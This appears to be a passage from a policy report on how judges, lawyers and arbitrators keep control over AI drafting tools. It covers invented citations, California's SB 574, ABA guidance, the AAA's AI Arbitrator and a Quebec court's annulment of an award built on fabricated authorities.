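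Judges may have to supervise both their staff and the AI tools their staff use. The AI text in the withdrawn orders came from an intern and a clerk, who should have checked it before a judge reviewed their work. If a clerk presents an AI memo as original research, the judge will check it for the mistakes a clerk would make. Requiring staff to mark AI-written passages and attach the search history would let the judge look for the mistakes AI tends to make.

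Dominguez Braswell wants AI tools themselves to make hidden choices visible. A tool could ask the judge to frame the issue before it offers anything, or flag facts that the judge has assumed without support in the record. It could save the judge's first impression and show it again at the end. She already uses prompts to make tools pause like this, but finds that the prompts work inconsistently. She warns that a badly designed pause could harden a first impression, and that the saved notes would need the same protection as a judge's private papers.

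Her proposal resembles the experiments in which people did better if they answered before seeing the advice, but nobody has yet shown that it improves rulings. A language model's answer may also depend on what the judge writes in the prompt. When Ho and Martin gave a model a question containing a false description of a precedent, its answer treated the description as true and built on it. A judge who writes down a first impression should therefore keep it out of the prompt until the draft is finished, because the model may otherwise produce a draft that agrees with it.

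## How far lawyers and arbitrators control the AI they use

Lawyers write much of what judges read, and many now draft it with language models. Lawyers are in some ways freer than judges to reject what a model produces, because no legislature or court leadership has recommended the model to them. But checking the draft takes time that someone has to pay for.

### Duties to the client and the cost of checking

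A lawyer works for one side, whereas a judge must be independent of both. The lawyer owes the client loyalty, competence and independent professional judgment, meaning advice based on the lawyer's own view of the client's interests. The client sets the goals and makes the biggest decisions, such as whether to settle. A lawyer who distrusts an AI tool's settlement figure can advise against it, but can't turn down an offer the client wants to accept.

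Lawyers also face penalties that judges mostly avoid. Courts can fine them, professional bodies can suspend them and clients can sue them, while American judges are generally immune from damages. Lawyers therefore have a strong reason to catch mistakes that a court or an opponent would notice. They have less reason to catch mistakes that nobody else is likely to see, such as a good argument missing from the draft.

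Cost pressure often discourages lawyers from checking AI output carefully. Suppose a model takes ten minutes to draft a brief that used to take ten hours, and a proper check takes four hours. If the firm charges a fixed fee, those four hours come out of its profit. If it bills by the hour, the client may ask why a finished draft needed so much work.

### Edits, predictions and drafts

Contract review software compares the other side's draft with the client's usual positions and suggests edits, which the lawyer can accept or reject one by one. Rejecting an edit takes one click, but deciding whether to reject it may take two minutes, so reviewing 60 edits could take two hours. The list also steers the lawyer towards the clauses it covers. If the software doesn't flag that the contract has no cap on the client's liability, the lawyer gets no prompt to add one. No judge reviews an ordinary contract,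 so the mistake may stay hidden until a dispute years later.

Other tools predict how a case will end. The Resolution Simulator, from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), gives one party a nonbinding simulated decision for planning and settlement talks, according to the American Arbitration Association's *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*. Such a prediction becomes a recommendation as soon as there is an offer on the table. Suppose a client claims $200,000, would spend another $20,000 on the case and has an offer of $90,000. If p is the chance of winning, continuing is worth more on average when

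p × 200,000 − 20,000 > 90,000, or p > 55%.

A forecast of a 60% chance of winning is in effect a recommendation to continue, while a lawyer who puts the chance at 50% would advise settling. If the client settles, nobody finds out which estimate was right, much as courts never learn what a detained defendant would have done if released. The simulator also uses only one party's submission, so its forecast may be too optimistic if that party omits the other side's best points.

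Lawyers who work from AI-drafted briefs face the same problem as judges who work from AI-drafted rulings. For example, a lawyer asks a model to defend a client against a claim for an unpaid invoice and gets a persuasive argument that the goods were defective. The lawyer checks every citation and improves the style. But the supplier also sued a month too late, and the draft doesn't mention it. Despite correcting the text thoroughly, the lawyer has relied on the draft for the choice of defense, and that choice was wrong.

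### What invented citations reveal

The most visible evidence on lawyers' control comes from court filings that cite nonexistent cases. The researcher Damien Charlotin maintains a database of decisions that deal with such material. *SB 574* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July 2026, puts his count at 1,641. In one California case that the committee describes, 21 of the 23 quotations in a lawyer's brief were fabricated.

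Looking up a case is one of the easiest checks, so each of these filings suggests that someone used AI output with hardly any review. The count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI-generated citations. 1,641 would be 1.6% of 100,000 such filings but 0.016% of 10 million. The database also misses every invented case that went unnoticed or that a judge handled without a written decision, and it includes filings by people who had no lawyer. A rise in the count could come from more careless lawyers, more use of AI or more alert judges.

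When a lawyer spots an invented case and deletes it, the error doesn't appear in a court decision, so the database records only the times lawyers failed to override the AI.

In 2025, Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues published a trial in which 127 law students did realistic legal tasks without AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with Vincent AI, a tool that retrieves legal sources before it answers. Both tools made the students faster on most tasks and generally improved their work. Students using o1-preview included some invented material in their work, while those using Vincent AI included about as little as those working without AI. o1-preview dates from 2024, and current models are much better.

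The trial graded finished work, so it doesn't show how many errors the students noticed and removed. A memo without errors could mean that the tool was reliable or that the student was careful. To tell which, researchers would have to give students a draft with planted errors. Courts could test judges in the same way.

Neither Charlotin's database nor the Schwarcz trial shows how often practicing lawyers reject an AI tool's suggestions, or how often they are right to do so. There is no equivalent of the bail data for lawyers, and court records can't provide one because drafts normally stay inside the law firm and are confidential.

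Experience with AI could make lawyers better at spotting its mistakes or less inclined to look for them. *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026), from the American Arbitration Association (AAA), describes a survey in which arbitration professionals who regularly used AI trusted it significantly more than those who didn't. They may have learned that it works well, stopped checking it, or started using it because they already trusted it. The title's claim that experience increases trust also calls for caution because the AAA sells an AI product.

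### What California forbids lawyers to delegate

California turned some of lawyers' duties into specific rules on AI with SB 574, which became law on 30 September 2026 as Chapter 858 of that year's statutes. It sets no start date, so it would ordinarily take effect on 1 January 2027. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026), bars lawyers from delegating "the practice of law" to generative AI but lets them use it "to assist". They must take reasonable steps to verify the output and correct errors, and must keep confidential information out of systems that unauthorized people can access. They must also disclose their use of generative AI to the court for all documents they submit.

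A separate provision bars court filings from containing any citation that a responsible attorney has not "personally verified", whether it came from a model or a colleague. Courts can impose sanctions, and law firms normally share responsibility for their lawyers' violations. However, the lawyer generally has 21 days to withdraw or correct the paper before a court can impose sanctions under this provision. A lawyer could therefore file an unchecked brief and fix it only if someone complains, although courts and the State Bar have other ways to punish that.

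It isn't clear how much work "verified" requires. The version the committee analyzed in July would have required the attorney to have "personally read and verified" every citation, but the enacted text omits "read". A lawyer might now argue that it is enough to confirm in a legal database that the case exists. A court could answer that nobody can verify a citation without knowing whether the case supports the argument, but the deletion makes that answer harder to defend.

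The statute also doesn't define "delegate". It allows assistance, so a lawyer may edit a machine draft. Choosing the arguments, having a model write them up and checking the result counts as assistance, while filing the draft unread counts as delegation. The unpaid invoice example falls between these, because the lawyer read and verified everything but the model made the most important decision in the case.

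A sensible test would be whether the lawyer made the choices that call for legal judgment, such as which defenses to raise and which points to concede. By that test, the lawyer with the invoice case delegated part of the job despite the careful edits. A lawyer who considered the late filing and had a reason to leave it out did not delegate that choice, even if the final text is the same. A short note of the alternatives the lawyer considered would be good evidence, but SB 574 doesn't require one. Courts will probably enforce the citation rule much more often than the ban on delegation, because anyone can find a false citation by checking the filing.

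The disclosure rule will help a little, but if nearly every lawyer uses AI, nearly every filing will carry a disclosure, and the statute doesn't require lawyers to describe what the tool did. The rule also doesn't cover judges. The July version would have required them to disclose reliance on generative AI, but the final version only directs the state's Judicial Council to revisit its own guidance.

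### The American and European bar guidance

The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, covers more of the decisions that lawyers make with AI. It is advisory because each state sets its own rules for lawyers. According to the opinion, lawyers may use AI output as a starting point but may not rely on it alone for work that calls for professional judgment. It also advises lawyers to consult the client if AI output will influence a significant decision, such as when a lawyer uses AI to predict the outcome of litigation. In the settlement example above, the lawyer should therefore tell the client that the 60% came from a tool and that the lawyer disagrees with it.

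Under the opinion, the amount of checking depends on the tool and the task, and a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts may not need to check every summary it produces. The size of that sample matters because if a lawyer checks 50 summaries and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 6%, or about 120 bad summaries in a set of 2,000. That error rate may be acceptable in a first search for relevant documents, but not if each contract could bind the client to pay millions.

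The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe published a guide to generative AI in October 2025. The guide treats independence, like confidentiality and competence, as a professional duty that AI can affect. It is therefore closer to CEPEJ's principle of user control than SB 574, whose detailed rules are mostly about accuracy.

### An arbitrator who reviews an AI's decision

In arbitration, the parties appoint a private decision-maker, and courts normally enforce the award. The American Arbitration Association (AAA) launched its AI Arbitrator in November 2025, giving AI a larger formal role than it has in any of the court systems described so far. The AI Arbitrator handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided from documents alone. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that the AAA trained the model on more than 1,500 real construction awards.

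Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), both sides consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision", which a human arbitrator reviews, revises, validates and finalizes. The AI selects the arbitrator from the association's list, but a party can have that person removed by objecting on grounds such as bias. Each side files its arguments and evidence in writing. The association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the rest of the process.

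| Stage | What the AI produces | Who can change it | Whether the parties see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | Summaries of each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities | The parties | Yes |
| Case overview | A summary of the case, the positions and key issues, with a timeline | The parties comment, and the arbitrator considers the comments | Yes |
| Key issues | An analysis of each issue | The arbitrator, by giving the AI feedback | No |
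| Award | A draft with the outcome, brief reasons, damages and costs | The arbitrator, who can approve, edit or rewrite any part | Only the final version |

The human arbitrator has complete formal control. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) allowed the arbitrator to rewrite the AI's draft, although the consent clause mentioned only reviewing, validating and finalizing it. In 2026 the association added "revising as needed" to the clause. This gave the arbitrator no new power, but it removed the suggestion that the arbitrator's job was to confirm the AI's decision.

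The process has some safeguards. The parties, who know their own case best, can correct the summaries before the arbitrator relies on them. The arbitrator also works on the issues before a draft award exists, and so has a chance to redirect the analysis early. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) suggests that the process may be more transparent than an ordinary AAA arbitration. That is plausible for the facts, but the parties never see the AI's reasoning, so they can't comment on it.

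Effective control is less certain. The award is due within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments, and the AAA extends this only in exceptional circumstances. An arbitrator who agrees with the draft can easily meet the deadline, but one who wants to decide the case differently must study the file and write new reasons in the same time. The budget is also small. The claimant pays $2,500, which has to cover both the AAA's fees and the arbitrator's pay. At $400 an hour, the whole amount would pay for just over six hours of the arbitrator's time.

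The rules don't require the arbitrator to record a provisional view before reading the AI's analysis, although experiments support this safeguard best. They also limit both the AI and the human to the arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. A strict reading would discourage an arbitrator from searching for a precedent that everyone else had missed.

The AAA advertises cases that finish 20–25% faster and cost 35–45% less, but its account of the process has no figures on how often arbitrators change a draft. It may have had few drafts to count. According to Quinn Emanuel, the AI Arbitrator had not issued its first award by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The savings the AAA announced in October 2025 came from early testing, so they don't show how much time arbitrators spend on review in real cases.

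Once there are enough awards, the AAA could compare each draft with the final version and publish how often arbitrators changed the winner or the amount. A low figure would be ambiguous, like any low override rate. But if arbitrators never changed the outcome in several hundred cases, it would be hard to argue that their review had much effect.

The American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* says the human is "ultimately responsible" for finding and correcting the AI's mistakes. Ben Green criticizes this kind of assurance in government policies. The responsibility is also largely moral, because under the rules the parties agree that neither the AAA nor the arbitrator can be liable for anything connected with the case.

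### Why a Quebec court annulled an award

In a Canadian case, an arbitrator relied on AI without the parties' agreement. An accommodation provider for adults and the association that represented it had claimed about C$1.2 million from Quebec's health authority. The parties had to pick an arbitrator from a list of ten. In August 2025, the arbitrator dismissed the claim because the association had missed a 90-day deadline to give notice of the dispute.

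The part of the award that contained the arbitrator's own analysis relied on false authorities. According to the law firm Gowling WLG, it cited three court cases, an academic article and an arbitral award that did not exist, as well as a labor tribunal decision that did not support the point. The losing side asked the Quebec Superior Court (2026) to annul the award.

The court could not annul the award simply because the arbitrator had made a legal mistake. Quebec judges may not review the merits of an award, even if it is "surprising, or even legally tenuous". The use of AI is not a ground for annulment either. But a court can annul an award if the arbitrator seriously departed from the agreed procedure, and the judge reasoned that this had happened.

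Parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to expect that person to decide, and the court held that this applies to the deliberations as well as the hearing. It also treated writing the reasons as part of deciding, because writing them often exposes a mistaken first impression. The court accepted that arbitrators can use researchers and clerks, as long as the arbitrators remain in charge of the reasons.

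The health authority argued that the court needed expert evidence before it could find that the arbitrator had used AI. The court disagreed and applied the ordinary civil test of whether this was more likely than not. According to translated extracts published by the Canadian lawyer Sookman (2026), the court concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and "abdicated his role in reviewing the result", because every legal source he relied on was invented. It annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

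The arbitrator's false citations are strong evidence that he didn't check his sources. They also reasonably suggest that a model made the decision, but this is less certain, because he could have reached his own view and then asked a chatbot for cases to support it. In South Africa, Judge Opperman had similar evidence about an acting judge and declined to make a finding before the acting judge could respond.

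The same court rejected the argument that the 90-day deadline was unlawful, partly because Quebec's Court of Appeal had upheld a comparable 120-day notice rule in a construction case. The arbitrator's conclusion was therefore defensible, and he could have cited real authority for it. A new arbitrator may well dismiss the claim again. This fits poorly with the court's finding that the breach probably had a significant effect on the result. The court reasoned that a party could reasonably believe a more thorough review would have made the arbitrator reconsider, which is a much easier test than showing that he would have decided differently.

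Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes a Canadian ruling as apparently the first in which a state court set aside an arbitral award drafted by AI. The court did not forbid arbitrators to use AI, and it thought an award might survive if that use was minimal or concerned a minor issue. The ruling could matter outside Canada because the court's ground for setting aside the award closely matches one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing awards abroad.

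Courts in the United States may be less receptive to challenges based on an arbitrator's use of AI. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) explains that federal law lets them overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as misconduct, bias, or an arbitrator exceeding the powers the parties granted. The law professor David Horton doubts that an invented citation alone would be enough. In LaPaglia v. Valve, a consumer alleged that an arbitrator had used ChatGPT to decide the dispute, but a federal court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the allegation.

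Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect overreliance on AI without obvious signs such as invented cases. The Quebec arbitrator's real failure was letting AI do the reasoning, which would have left no sign if a newer model had cited the genuine 120-day case.

### What the parties' consent can justify

The best argument for the AI Arbitrator is that the parties consent to it. An arbitrator's power comes from the parties' agreement, so two construction companies that want a quick, cheap decision have a strong claim to get one from an AI with a human reviewer. The Quebec court annulled the award because the parties were promised one decision-maker and apparently got another. Parties who use the AI Arbitrator, by contrast, know in advance that a model will make the preliminary decision. A criminal defendant has no comparable choice, which is a good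 reason to allow more AI in commercial arbitration than in sentencing.

The parties consent to a decision that a human reviews. If the arbitrator signs the AI's draft without reading it, the parties haven't received what they agreed to, and they would have great difficulty finding out. They never see the draft, and under the rules they agree not to call the arbitrator or staff of the American Arbitration Association (AAA) as witnesses. They can ask for documents from the case, but the AAA decides which are confidential. Openly offering a fully automated decision might respect the parties' choice better than a human review they can't observe, though Amy Schmitz, a law professor, told Bloomberg Government that American courts might not enforce an award made entirely by AI.

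Consent also has to be free. At present, a respondent whose contract provides for ordinary AAA arbitration can refuse the AI version and have a human arbitrator from the start. The AAA expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment cases, where companies often write arbitration clauses into standard contracts. A new employee who signs such a contract has only formally agreed to the AI Arbitrator. Consent is a much weaker justification in these cases, especially if the employer knows from experience how the model tends to decide.

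SB 574 makes no exception for consent, so its ban on delegating "any part" of an arbitrator's decision-making appears to apply even if both sides want an AI to do the work. The AAA opposed the bill, and the law firm Reed Smith (2026) concluded from an early draft that the bill would keep the AI Arbitrator out of arbitrations based in California.

The enacted wording can be read more than one way. The AAA could reply that the arbitrator delegates nothing, because the parties themselves assign the first decision to the AI and the human then decides independently. But analyzing the key issues is surely part of deciding a case, and the AAA calls the AI's output a decision in its rules. The Legislature removed an express ban on giving AI tasks that could influence an arbitrator's decisions, which might mean the enacted rule is narrower. However, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and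 Consumer Protection had described the earlier, longer list as mostly different ways of saying "delegate", so the shorter text may prohibit the same things.

The section on arbitrators sets no penalty of its own, so the dispute is most likely to reach a court when a losing party tries to overturn an award. Federal law could then override the state's ban, because it requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements as written and limits state rules that interfere with arbitration. Horton expects a categorical ban on AI to face this objection.

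Giving parties better information would strengthen the argument from consent without requiring a ban. The AAA could tell them how often its arbitrators change the outcome of a draft, and could give both sides the draft along with the final award so they can see what the arbitrator changed. If the draft was unchanged, the parties still wouldn't know whether the arbitrator had reached the same decision independently, unless the arbitrator had recorded a provisional decision before the AI produced its analysis.
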